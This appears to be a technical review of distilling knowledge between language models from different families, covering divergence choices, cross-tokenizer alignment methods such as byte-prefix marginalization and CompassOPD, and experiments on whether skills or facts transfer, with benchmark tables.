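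Song and Zheng point out that scoring only the chosen token can make a bad token less likely without showing which token should replace it. If the student almost never writes the right token, this scoring does little to raise that token's probability directly. Developers therefore usually train the student on the teacher's text first and then switch to on-policy distillation.

Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, tested the method with Google's T5 models. On summarisation, on-policy students improved 2.1 times as much over their starting point as students trained with older distillation methods. The ratio was 1.7 on translation and 1.9 on arithmetic. The T5 models had all learned from the same datasets, so these tests show that on-policy training helps, but not how well it works between unrelated models.

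On-policy distillation needs a teacher that can score text it didn't write. *SODA* (2026) notes that this rules out commercial services that return only text, and instead contrasts the teacher's answers with a single batch of the student's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps the student's answers up to date and judges them using a set of the teacher's answers to the same prompt. These methods recover some of the benefit of on-policy training, but must infer the teacher's preferences from finished answers instead of reading them token by token.

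### What each direction rewards

The choice between the two divergences matters when the student is too small to match the teacher exactly. If it could match the teacher, both divergences would fall to zero and either would work. Suppose the teacher gives 0.49 to each of two good tokens and 0.02 to a bad one. One student puts 0.96 on a single good token and 0.02 on each of the other two tokens. Another spreads its probability too widely, with 0.3 on each good token and 0.4 on the bad one.

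| | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student that bets on one good token | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Student that spreads too widely | 0.42 | 0.90 |

Forward divergence favours a student that spreads its probability too widely, because it heavily penalises giving low probability to any token that is likely under the teacher. Reverse divergence favours a student that concentrates on one good token, because it penalises generating tokens that are unlikely under the teacher but adds little penalty for missing other likely ones.

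Forward and reverse divergence also need slightly different access to the teacher. When a developer uses only a short list of tokens, forward divergence takes the teacher's most likely tokens and reverse divergence takes the student's, as Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl* explains. A service that returns only the teacher's top few probabilities may therefore be enough for forward divergence but not for reverse divergence.

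*MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse divergence because a small student should write a few things well and avoid low-quality text. However, this makes the student's output less varied. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), reverse divergence makes students overconfident and passes on the teacher's less likely alternatives poorly. In *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Jin, Min and colleagues also found that it gives unstable guidance where the teacher is uncertain, so they add forward divergence there. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the best choice of divergence depends on the task.

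### When two tokenizers cut the same word differently

Both divergences require the teacher and student to give probabilities to the same tokens, but models from different families often don't. In an example from *SimCT*, the teacher's tokenizer splits "happy" into "hap" and "py", while the student's splits it into "ha", "pp" and "y". If the student's vocabulary lacks "hap", the student has no probability to compare with the teacher's. And after the student writes "ha", the text ends partway through the teacher's token "hap", where the teacher makes no prediction.

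The simplest solution that still uses probabilities is to compare whole chunks of text. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (2025) finds the places where both tokenizers have a boundary and multiplies the token probabilities between them. Suppose the teacher gives "hap" a probability of 0.6 and then "py" 0.9, so "happy" gets 0.54. The student splits the word into three pieces and gives them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, so "happy" gets 0.27. The loss compares 0.54 with 0.27, and also compares the two models' probabilities for anything other than "happy", 0.46 and 0.73.

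This comparison works for any pair of tokenizers, but it discards a lot of information. The student learns that "happy" should be twice as likely, but not which alternatives should become less likely. In the method's main test across families, an 8-billion-weight Llama mathematics model taught Gemma2 2B. The student averaged 52.6% on two mathematics benchmarks with chunk matching alone and 53.3% when it also trained normally on the same texts. Normal training without a teacher produced an average of 51.7%, and the teacher scored 74.6%. The teacher's probabilities added at most 1.6 points, and each score was uncertain by about 0.7 points.

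Tokenizers can also make the teacher's probabilities misleading. Phan, Khisti and Ullrich (2025), in *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation*, give the example of the unfinished sum "111+11=12". The next character should be 2, but Llama 3 has a single token for "122" and would have used it if another 2 were coming, so after receiving "12" as a complete token it will never add a 2. A student that reads one character at a time would wrongly learn that 2 doesn't come next. Phan and colleagues show how to calculate the exact probabilities that a teacher implies for another tokenizer's tokens, for the most common type of tokenizer. The exact calculation is slow in the general case, so they also provide a faster approximation.

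Combining chunk matching with on-policy training requires dividing each chunk's score among the student's tokens. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) does this by multiplying the logarithms of the student's token probabilities by a single factor, chosen so that the chunk's probability matches the teacher's. For "happy", the student's probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 become targets of about 0.72, 0.79 and 0.95, whose product is the teacher's 0.54. With Qwen3-8B as the teacher, this method raised the average score across six tests from 35.1 to 40.7 for a Llama model that had already trained on 400,000 synthetic examples. Chunk matching without on-policy training reached only 35.7.

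*SimCT* keeps more of the teacher's preferences by comparing several possible continuations at once. These include every token the two models share, plus short multi-token pieces, such as "happy", that both can produce. It scores each piece by the average log-probability of its tokens, so a word isn't penalised because one model splits it into more tokens. It then turns each model's scores into probabilities and compares the two sets using reverse divergence.

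With Qwen2.5-7B as the teacher, SimCT raised Gemma's average score from 30.94 to 32.80 and that of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini from 51.30 to 55.06. Using only the shared tokens raised Gemma's score to 31.12 and Phi's to 52.02. SimCT closed about 47% of the gap between Phi and its teacher, but only 7% of the much larger gap for Gemma.

Yang and colleagues also keep some alternatives to the actual text. If one model writes "120" as a single token and the other writes "1", "2", "0", they hold the "1" and "2" fixed and compare the models on every number from 120 to 129. In tests on two students with 1 billion weights each, this method beat chunk matching by 1.3 to 3.3 points. It also beat distillation from a teacher with the student's own tokenizer, so a better teacher from another family can be worth the extra work.

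Byte-prefix marginalization goes further and gives the student a target for its whole vocabulary. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization*, use the fact that both models' tokens stand for the same underlying bytes, the units in which computers store text. Each teacher token w passes its probability to φ(w), the longest student token that w begins with. The target for student token u is then

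t(u) = Σ q(w), summed over every w for which φ(w) = u.

Suppose the teacher gives 0.5 to "Bread", 0.2 to "Break" and 0.1 to "Brown", and the student's longest matching token for each is "Br". The student's target for "Br" is the sum, 0.8. Once the student has written "Br", its targets for finishing the word are 0.5/0.8 (about 0.63) for "ead", 0.2/0.8 (0.25) for "eak" and 0.1/0.8 (about 0.13) for "own". Any probability with no matching student token goes into a separate category, so the total is still 1. A student token that straddles one of the teacher's token boundaries, like the "pp" in "happy", doesn't fit this scheme, but such cases made up less than 1% of positions in training.

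Wang and colleagues used the method on-policy to train Qwen3.5-2B with three different teachers. Before training, the student averaged 24.7 across six mathematics and coding benchmarks.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student trained on teacher's text | Best earlier method using probabilities | Byte-prefix marginalization | Share of gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 33.8 | 35.3 | 39.0 | 33.5% |
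| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 34.9 | 34.2 | 41.5 | 43.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 | 38.7 | 34.4% |

The method did best with each of the three teachers, but it closed less than half of the gap each time. The first row is weak evidence about unrelated families, since both models are Qwen models with different tokenizers. These figures come from forward divergence, which worked best in all three cases. With the default, a mixture of forward and reverse divergence, the shares of the gap closed fall to about 26%, 36% and 22%.

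An early version of the method failed on code. Programs use runs of spaces to indent lines, and the two tokenizers split those runs differently. The student's targets at these positions reflected how the teacher's tokenizer split the spaces rather than how far the teacher would have indented the line. In one training run, the share of the student's programs that worked fell from 49% to 9%, while its mathematics was unaffected. These positions made up about 3.5% of the aligned positions in code, and leaving them out of the loss prevented the drop.

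*Beyond Token Alignment* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes another way to mistake a tokenizer's habits for knowledge. After "Br", a student might complete "Bread" with either "ead" or "eads", and the teacher's probability for "Bread" doesn't determine how to divide that probability between them. The paper's method therefore trains only the total probability of all valid completions. With Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student reached 79.8% of the teacher's score, compared with 62.0% for the best earlier methods. This measure is more generous than the share of the gap closed. By the same measure, the student in Wang and colleagues' test would have scored 37% before any training and 58% after closing a third of the gap.

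## What has been shown to pass between unrelated models?

Distillation can pass useful abilities between models that started from different weights, including abilities in image recognition, mathematics and general reasoning. In the best-known case, Qwen and Llama models learned to work through hard problems by training on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. Such students learn more than their teacher's style, but it is less clear how much of the ability they already had. Facts pass less reliably than skills. There is only modest evidence that one student can combine the knowledge of several unrelated teachers.

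### From image models to FuseLLM

In their 2023 paper *One-for-All*, Hao, Guo and colleagues trained 15 student image models on ImageNet, each with a teacher of a different design from its own. The models were convolutional networks such as ResNet, transformers, or a simpler type called the MLP. Every student was 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points more accurate than the same model trained alone.

A ResNet50 student reached 79.86% accuracy alone, 80.64% with a larger ResNet as its teacher, and 81.33% with a transformer as its teacher. This shows that the best available teacher may have a different design from the student. The transformer was also more accurate than the larger ResNet (86.53% against 82.83%), so the result doesn't show that a different design is an advantage in itself.

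The student's accuracy depended heavily on what it copied. When a small transformer learned to match the internal features of a convolutional network, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 72.6% to 24.1%. Hao and colleagues instead added temporary branches that turned the student's internal features into class predictions, and compared those with the teacher's final predictions. With this method, the same student reached 78.3%.

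Those students learned from a teacher during their main training, but pooling also has to work between models that have both finished training. Roth, Thede and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them*, studied arbitrary pairs from a public library of image models. Even the weaker model of a pair had usually learned something that the stronger one lacked. Ordinary distillation often overwrote what the student already knew, so they had the student learn from the other model on training images where that model was more reliable, and from a frozen copy of itself on the rest. Nearly all the pairs then produced a better student. However, the models had mostly learned from the same images, so this tested whether they could share different ways of recognising things, not different information.

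Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models*, which introduced FuseLLM. They started with three separately trained models of about 7 billion weights each: Llama-2, OpenLLaMA and MPT. For each passage of text, they took the probabilities of whichever model predicted it best and trained Llama-2 to match them. Its average score on 27 difficult reasoning tasks rose from 39.70 to 41.75. Further training on the same text without the other two models raised it only to 40.44, so those models may have contributed about 1.3 points. The gain is small, but Llama-2 was already the best of the three on these tasks, so it wasn't just catching up with a stronger model.

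### What DeepSeek-R1 taught other companies' models

The Chinese company DeepSeek developed R1 mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an early version improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME while learning to write long solutions in which it checked its work and tried other approaches.

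DeepSeek then used R1 to help produce about 800,000 training examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on the text. None of these students shared a base with R1. Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on R1's text, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead. A Llama student with 70 billion weights reached 70.0%, so the method also worked outside the Qwen family. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), both students outperformed OpenAI's o1-mini in mathematics.

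*DAPO* (2025) achieved a better reinforcement-learning result with the same Qwen base, reaching 50% in half as many training steps. This was still more than 20 points below the distilled model's score.

A much smaller experiment gave a similar result. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and had R1 solve each one once. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all the solutions, including the 15% or so with wrong answers. They compared the resulting model with three that other groups had trained from the same base with reinforcement learning, using between 8,000 and 57,000 problems. The tests were two later AIME competitions and the February 2025 HMMT, another demanding contest for school students.

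| Test | Base model | Best reinforcement-learning model | Trained on R1's solutions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 16.8% | 50.6% | 61.2% |
| AIME 2024, best of eight | 46.9% | 71.3% | 82.7% |
| AIME 2025, one attempt | 8.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025, best of eight | 27.9% | 53.4% | 74.7% |
| HMMT 2025, one attempt | 1.9% | 20.9% | 34.6% |
| HMMT 2025, best of eight | 10.0% | 38.3% | 65.0% |

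The student also improved from 34.9% to 60.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, even though it trained only on math problems. But the best reinforcement-learning model scored 57.7%, so the teacher's advantage was much smaller there.

### One student with several teachers

R1's students each had one main teacher. Pooling requires a student to learn different things from different models, and here the results are weaker.

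In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) developed a way to match probabilities across tokenizers and used it to train Llama-3.2-1B with up to three teachers. Two of the teachers, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, were unrelated to the student. The third, Llama-3.2-3B, came from the student's own family. The table shows the student's average accuracy on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and its score on one of them, GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems.

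| Teachers | Five-test average | GSM8K |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, before training | 33.96 | 5.69 |
| None, after training on the same text | 36.63 | 10.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.40 | 12.89 |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.85 | 15.54 |
| Phi-4-mini | 39.18 | 19.11 |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B | 40.48 | 20.39 |
| Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B | 38.49 | 14.63 |
| All three | 40.15 | 19.18 |

The student did better with either unrelated teacher than with no teacher. With Phi-4-mini as its teacher, it gained 2.55 points more than from the text alone, and its GSM8K score nearly doubled. It still scored far below its teacher's average of 63.70.

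Sreenivas and colleagues highlight a further gain of 1.30 points from combining "complementary" teachers, which came from adding the Llama teacher to Phi-4-mini. Combining the two unrelated teachers worked worse than using either alone, perhaps because both were strong in mathematics and had little to add to each other. So the experiment shows that a student can learn from an unrelated teacher and a related one at once, but it doesn't show a benefit from combining two unrelated teachers.

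In *Latent-MOPD* (Fang, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a student model with 1.5 billion weights wrote answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. Each subject had its own teacher, a specialist model with 7 billion weights, which scored the student's answers. The student also learned to match some of the teachers' internal states, which requires access to more than their outputs.

They measured how much of the initial gap between the student and the best teacher on each test was closed by training. Learning from the teachers' token probabilities alone closed 16% of the gap, and adding their internal states raised this to 26%. On the 2024 AIME, for example, the student improved from 29.2% to 39.4%, while the best teacher scored 64.4%. Training was short, with fewer than 2,000 problems, so more might have helped.

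All four models were built on Qwen, although Fang and colleagues call the teachers "cross-family". One teacher and the student came from the same series of R1-distilled models. The result shows that one student can learn from several larger specialists in different subjects, but it is weak evidence about unrelated models. In the paper's other main experiment, the student learned from three specialists of its own size that shared its base model. Its recovery rate was 105%, so on average it slightly surpassed the best specialist in each test.

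### Did the students learn a skill or a style?

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers, using up to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged the students' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the students had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks the training examples barely covered. They had learned ChatGPT's fluent style without its accuracy, and the raters hadn't noticed.

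Competition mathematics is a good test of whether R1's students learned more than its style, because only correct answers score. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that only sounded like R1 would almost always be wrong. The large gains on new competitions therefore show that these students learned to solve problems.

Style may still have played a part. Hu and colleagues found that their student had picked up R1's habit of writing "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively", words that the base model and the reinforcement-learning models rarely used. These words often come just before the model checks a step or changes its approach. When the researchers blocked the most distinctive ones, the student's performance dropped but remained comparable. The student also tried to express the same doubts and changes of direction in other ways, so it seems to have learned the habit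 of checking and changing its approach as well as the words.

The 2023 finding and the later ones are compatible. Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation helped little on tasks the training examples didn't cover well, and recommended stronger base models. R1's students had stronger bases and examples that showed every step of the work in the subjects being tested. Their success therefore doesn't mean that a few thousand conversations with a chatbot would transfer its general ability.

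It also remains a problem that a student's writing can improve without becoming more accurate. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used two teachers of the same size, one trained to reason and one not, to train students with fewer than a billion weights. The reasoning teacher's students wrote better summaries overall. But in a separate check of faithfulness to the source, its student scored 73.1 and the other teacher's student scored 77.8, a difference that could be due to chance.

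### Was the ability already there?

Even a real improvement in problem-solving may not be a new ability. A base model has been trained on a great deal of mathematics and can sometimes solve problems that it usually gets wrong. Distillation could raise its score just by making those rare successes more common. This explanation is plausible when 920 examples are enough to greatly improve a model with 32 billion weights, since so few solutions can't contain much mathematics that is new to the model.

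One way to check is to give the original model many attempts at each problem. If it succeeds c times in n attempts, the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts would succeed is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. A model that solves a problem 5 times in 40 has a 12.5% chance of solving it in one attempt, but a 69% chance of solving it at least once in eight. If the original model catches up with the distilled one when both get many attempts, distillation mainly made it more reliable.

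In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the distilled model did better in one attempt than the base model did in eight, on all three competitions. But its answers were much longer, averaging about 14,000 tokens on the 2024 AIME against about 1,100 for the base model. Eight of the base model's attempts totaled only about 9,000 tokens, so it might do better with more attempts. The result makes it unlikely that the distilled model merely became more consistent, but eight attempts are too few to rule it out.

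Studies disagree on whether on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores the student's own text, still helps when the student gets many attempts at a problem. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reviews both sides. Qwen3's developers reported that distillation improved the chance of solving a mathematics problem within 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not. Other studies found that, given enough attempts, the original models matched or beat their distilled versions. Ding and Zhang (2026) matched the gains from on-policy distillation without a teacher, by training the student to avoid tokens it already considered unlikely. When gains can be matched this way, they are not evidence that knowledge passed from one model to another.

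A related control is to train the student on its own answers, so that it gets practice without a teacher. Tu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B on a set of chemistry tasks in *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation*. The student's score rose from 19.34 to 21.06 when it learned from its own answers, and to 31.33 when it learned instead from those of Intern-S1-mini, a model specialised in science that scored 34.80. Most of the improvement therefore depended on the teacher. The two models are probably related, because Intern-S1-mini was built on a Qwen3 model, although Tu and colleagues present the result as a transfer between families.

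Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) looked for the teacher's influence in the answers of R1's Qwen students in *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*. For each sentence a student wrote in a test, they calculated how likely the teacher, the student before distillation, and the student after distillation were to write it at that point. They attributed a sentence to the teacher if the teacher was much more likely to write it than the original student. If both were about equally likely to write it but the distilled student was more likely, they counted it as an existing habit that distillation had strengthened.

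Sentences from the teacher and sentences reflecting the student's own strengthened habits were both common, and together they made up more than 70% of the sentences on average. Sentences from the teacher appeared more often in correct answers than in wrong ones. In these students, which had 7 and 8 billion weights, the strengthened habits appeared more often in wrong answers. This suggests that much of the benefit came from what the teacher supplied, and that drawing out what a student already has can do harm. The labels are relative, however, because the original student was less likely to write a sentence attributed to the teacher but might still have written it.

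Liu and colleagues also tested the idea by choosing training solutions that contained more of these teacher sentences. This raised average scores on four mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.5 points compared with choosing solutions at random. Scores improved for four pairings of teacher and student, including one in which an OpenAI model taught a Qwen model. Because the method counted these sentences instead of measuring their share of each solution, it also favoured longer solutions, which may explain some of the gain.

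### Why skills passed more easily than facts

The cleanest way to test whether a student has gained a new ability is to start with one that almost never succeeds and control exactly what its teacher has learned. Tang and Yang did this with invented facts and an invented skill.

1. The facts were tables of random digits. A table might combine 1234 and 5678 into 9025, looking up one pair of digits at a time. Since the entries followed no rule, a model could only memorise them.
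2. The skill was working through a calculation with branches. The student already knew 20 tables and could apply them in a chain, such as ((a∘b)∘c)∘d. It almost always failed on a branching problem, such as (a∘b)∘(c∘d), where it had to keep the first result until it had worked out the second.
3. One teacher learned five extra tables, and another learned to handle branches. A third was simply an unchanged copy of the student, as a control.
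4. Each teacher then trained a fresh copy of the student by on-policy distillation with the reverse divergence.

The skill transferred almost completely. Averaged over four models, students of the branching teacher solved 79.10% of problems whose structure had appeared in neither their own training nor the teacher's, compared with 0.72% for students of the unchanged teacher. Everything else was the same, so the improvement must have come from what the teacher had learned. But the models had probably encountered brackets in ordinary arithmetic before the experiment, so even this skill may not have been entirely new to them.

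The facts mostly didn't pass. Students of the teacher with five extra tables correctly answered 13.12% of simple questions about them, compared with 0.03% for the control. This score understates what they learned, because all four digits of an answer had to be right. If errors were independent, a student that had learned 60% of the entries would score about 13% (0.6⁴).

The choice of loss explained much of the failure. A student that hasn't learned a fact almost never generates the right digit, and the reverse divergence barely penalises this omission. Switching to the forward divergence raised accuracy on the new facts from 10.95% to 54.10% for a Qwen student and from 32.95% to 94.10% for a Gemma student. Whether the student or the teacher generated the training text made almost no difference to accuracy on these facts. The paper's title is too broad, because on-policy distillation did teach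 new knowledge when it used the forward divergence.

Tang and Yang found a similar contrast between facts and skills with real material, again using the reverse divergence. They trained one teacher on 809 questions about events from 2026 and another on competition mathematics. The first teacher answered 84.55% of its questions correctly, but its student's score fell from 11.25% to 9.64%. The second teacher's student improved from 17.41% to 23.88% on 201 new mathematics problems. This gain was only 13 problems, and the first teacher's student gained four without being taught any mathematics, so the real-world evidence that skills transfer is much weaker than the evidence from the artificial test.

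All the teachers in these experiments shared their student's base model, so the results show what distillation can transfer under controlled conditions, but not how much would pass between unrelated models. The explanation for the missing facts should still apply to unrelated models, because it depends on the student's probabilities and not on the teacher's weights. It also suggests that training on a teacher's text, as R1's students did, should pass on facts better, because the loss is then effectively the forward divergence. The text would still have to contain the facts, since a student can't work out an arbitrary fact from other facts.

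## Does a student learn less from an unrelated teacher?

A student often learns less from an unrelated teacher, especially in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores the student's own text. But being unrelated hinders distillation less than it hinders merging. An unrelated teacher usually still helps, though a much stronger one may help no more than a weaker one. The most important factor seems to be how similarly the two models continue the same text, and even models from the same family can differ in this. Training the student on the teacher's text first reduces the problem.

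### When a better teacher made no difference

In *CompassOPD*, Gu, Si and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B by on-policy distillation with two teachers of similar ability, a larger Qwen3 model and a model from the later Qwen3.5 series. The student's mathematics scores kept rising with the Qwen3 teacher but soon levelled off with the Qwen3.5 teacher, even though the student had first trained on the Qwen3.5 teacher's solutions.

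The researchers then tried a much weaker Qwen3.5 teacher. The two Qwen3.5 teachers' average scores were 16.7 points apart, but their students' scores differed by only 0.1. An identity that Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, use shows how this can happen:

student's shortfall = teacher's shortfall + gap between teacher and student,

where a shortfall is the distance below an ideal model's score. A better teacher reduces the first term on the right, but the student benefits only if the second doesn't grow by as much. Here it grew by 16.6 points.

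To find out why, Gu and colleagues had three Qwen3.5 models score the same student-written text. Two were the teachers, with 35 billion and 4 billion weights, and the third was a model with 0.8 billion weights that was worse at reasoning than the student. This smallest model pushed the student in the same direction as the strongest teacher on 70.0% of the pieces of text. Chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, so the agreement is only moderate, but it suggests that much of the strongest teacher's signal had little to do with its reasoning ability.

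Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 both come from Alibaba, so this test provides no direct evidence about rival developers. It also doesn't isolate the effect of a shared base (which matters for other things, such as whether hidden traits pass between related models). Qwen3-4B and its Qwen3 teacher differ in size and architecture, so they don't share a base. The Qwen3 teacher's advantage probably came from something else the series has in common, such as training data or methods.

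### Separating a family's habits from its ability

Gu and colleagues split the teacher's signal into two parts. Let p be the student's probability for a piece of text it wrote, q the strong teacher's, and r that of the teacher's tiny relative. Then

log q − log p = (log r − log p) + (log q − log r).

The left side is the ordinary signal, which makes the text more likely when positive. The first bracket is the offset, the signal the tiny model would give on its own. The second bracket is the shift, the change between the tiny model and the strong one.

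Suppose the student starts a certain step with "Thus" 50% of the time, the strong teacher 20%, and the teacher's tiny relative 10%. The ordinary signal is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, so training makes "Thus" less likely. This signal is the sum of an offset of log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, and a shift of log(0.2/0.1), or +0.69. The student learns to use "Thus" less, even though the teacher uses it twice as often as the tiny model, because the teacher's whole family uses it rarely.

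CompassOPD removes the offset and trains on the shift. To stop the student from drifting ever further in the same direction, it also subtracts half of the change that training has already made to the logarithm of the student's probability. In the idealised case, the two forces balance when the student's probability is proportional to

p₀(q/r)²,

where p₀ is its original probability. For "Thus", treating all other openings as one alternative, this target is about 84%. Ordinary distillation would aim for the teacher's 20%. CompassOPD therefore doesn't make the student resemble the teacher. It takes the difference between a weak and a strong member of the teacher's family and applies an exaggerated version of it to the student.

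The table gives average scores on seven mathematics tests. Granite comes from IBM, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and Ministral from Mistral. Both kinds of on-policy distillation started from the student that had already trained on the teacher's text.

| Student | Teacher | Before training | Trained on teacher's text | Then ordinary on-policy distillation | Then CompassOPD instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
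| Granite4.1-3B | Qwen3.5-35B | 12.7 | 24.4 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Granite4.1-3B | Qwen3-30B | 12.7 | 24.7 | 28.7 | 31.9 |
| Granite4.1-3B | Ministral-3-14B | 12.7 | 22.7 | 24.1 | 26.6 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Qwen3.5-35B | 12.8 | 30.4 | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3.5-35B | 26.2 | 28.8 | 34.9 | 37.1 |

CompassOPD beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 1.8 to 5.5 points, but the ordinary method also worked across families. Including the first stage, it raised every student's score by 8.8 to 20.1 points. For Granite and OLMo, most of that gain came from the teacher's text, and having the teacher score the student's own text added only 1.0 to 4.0 points. That scoring added 6.2 points for Qwen3-4B, the only student from the same developer as its teacher, but one student is weak evidence.

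Two further tests with Granite support the diagnosis. When Gu and colleagues gradually put the offset back, the score fell steadily and most of the advantage disappeared. With the offset removed, better teachers again produced better students. Granite scored 26.5 with a 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 teacher, 28.7 with 4 billion, 29.5 with 9 billion and 30.9 with 35 billion. Even with the smallest of these teachers, Granite scored higher than it did with the largest under the ordinary method.

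"Cross-family offset" is a slightly too specific name for what Gu and colleagues remove. The offset contains every difference between the tiny model and the student, including the tiny model's weaker reasoning, and two models from the same family would have an offset too. The results show that subtracting a weak relative of the teacher helps, but not how much of the improvement comes from removing family habits.

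The method also requires a suitable weaker model related to the teacher, which the teacher's developer may not have released. Gu and colleagues made a substitute for a teacher that sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. They ran the same model with one specialised sub-network active instead of eight. Using this substitute raised Granite's score to 28.8, a gain a little over 60% as large as the one from using the separate tiny model.

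### Compatible, but with something new to teach

Similar failures occur within model families. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) compared two Qwen3 teachers for a small Qwen3 base model. The teachers each had 4 billion weights and broadly comparable scores. One was Alibaba's finished model, and the researchers made the other by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 4-billion-weight base model. The second teacher produced a clearly better student. The researchers attribute this to its "thinking patterns" being closer to those of the student, which was itself an unfinished base model.

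They measured this closeness as token overlap. At each position in the student's text, they listed the 16 tokens that each model considered most likely to come next, and calculated

overlap = number of tokens on both lists / 16,

averaged over all positions. If the lists have 12 tokens in common, for instance, the overlap is 75%.

In a successful run, overlap rose from about 72% (between 11 and 12 shared tokens) to 91% (between 14 and 15). The shared tokens accounted for 97–99% of the probability in both models, and training on them alone worked about as well as training on the student's whole list. In an unsuccessful run, overlap stagnated.

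The student behind these figures was R1-Distill-1.5B, one of the small Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. The teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after further reinforcement learning. Even these closely related models began with an overlap of only about 72%, so there is no reason to expect unrelated models to reach 91%.

The unsuccessful run used the same student with a larger teacher, R1-Distill-7B. This teacher scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, but the student didn't improve at all. With JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, the student had closed more than 80% of the gap between them. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the two R1-distilled models having learned from the same data by the same recipe, which left the larger one with nothing new to teach. The same student learned much more from a version of the 7-billion-weight model that had gone through more reinforcement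 learning.

They also ran the experiment backwards, making JustRL-1.5B the student. When its teacher was R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it had been before reinforcement learning, it lost everything it had gained from that training. When its teacher was R1-Distill-7B, which scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B, it fell to about the same level. As with the two Qwen3.5 teachers, two models of very different ability had nearly the same effect on the student. Here, though, all the models came from one family, so a difference in family can't be the whole explanation in either case.

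All these models descend from Qwen, and all the tests were in mathematics, so the experiments are better evidence of what makes a teacher compatible than of how often unrelated teachers are compatible.

### How a mismatch blocks learning

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, worked out why a student struggles to learn tokens that it rarely uses. When the teacher scores only the token that the student wrote, a simplified analysis puts the change in that token's probability, p, between one and two times

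p(1 − p)² × learning rate × size of the teacher's signal.

For the same signal, a token with a 1% probability therefore moves only about a fifteenth as far as one with a 30% probability.

They found that overlap can miss this problem and that coverage was a better warning sign. Coverage is the total probability that the student gives to the teacher's top tokens, the shortest list that makes up 90% of the teacher's probability. Where coverage was low, students often moved further from the teacher during training, or improved only slightly compared with the size of the mismatch.

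In some runs, overlap stayed high while the student produced long, repetitive answers. Zhang and colleagues call this "spurious agreement" and trace one case to the student ending its answers with a token that the teacher almost never used there. Training made this token less likely without teaching the student how the teacher ends answers. Because all positions share the same weights, training on one position affects the others. In one batch, the ending token alone accounted for almost a third of this influence among the sampled positions, so a minor mismatch in how answers end can interfere with learning mathematics.

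### Why family is a poor guide to the best teacher

The choice of teacher also matters when the student trains on the teacher's own text. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) had 11 teachers solve the same 5,000 mathematics problems and trained five students on each teacher's solutions, giving 55 teacher-student pairs. The table shows six of the teachers and two of the students, with average scores on four mathematics tests.

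| Teacher | Teacher's score | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-7B student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 15.2 | 40.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 28.2 | 51.8 |
| Nemotron-Super | 82.3 | 23.7 | 48.3 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 72.7 | 14.5 | 35.2 |
| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 22.8 | 47.6 |

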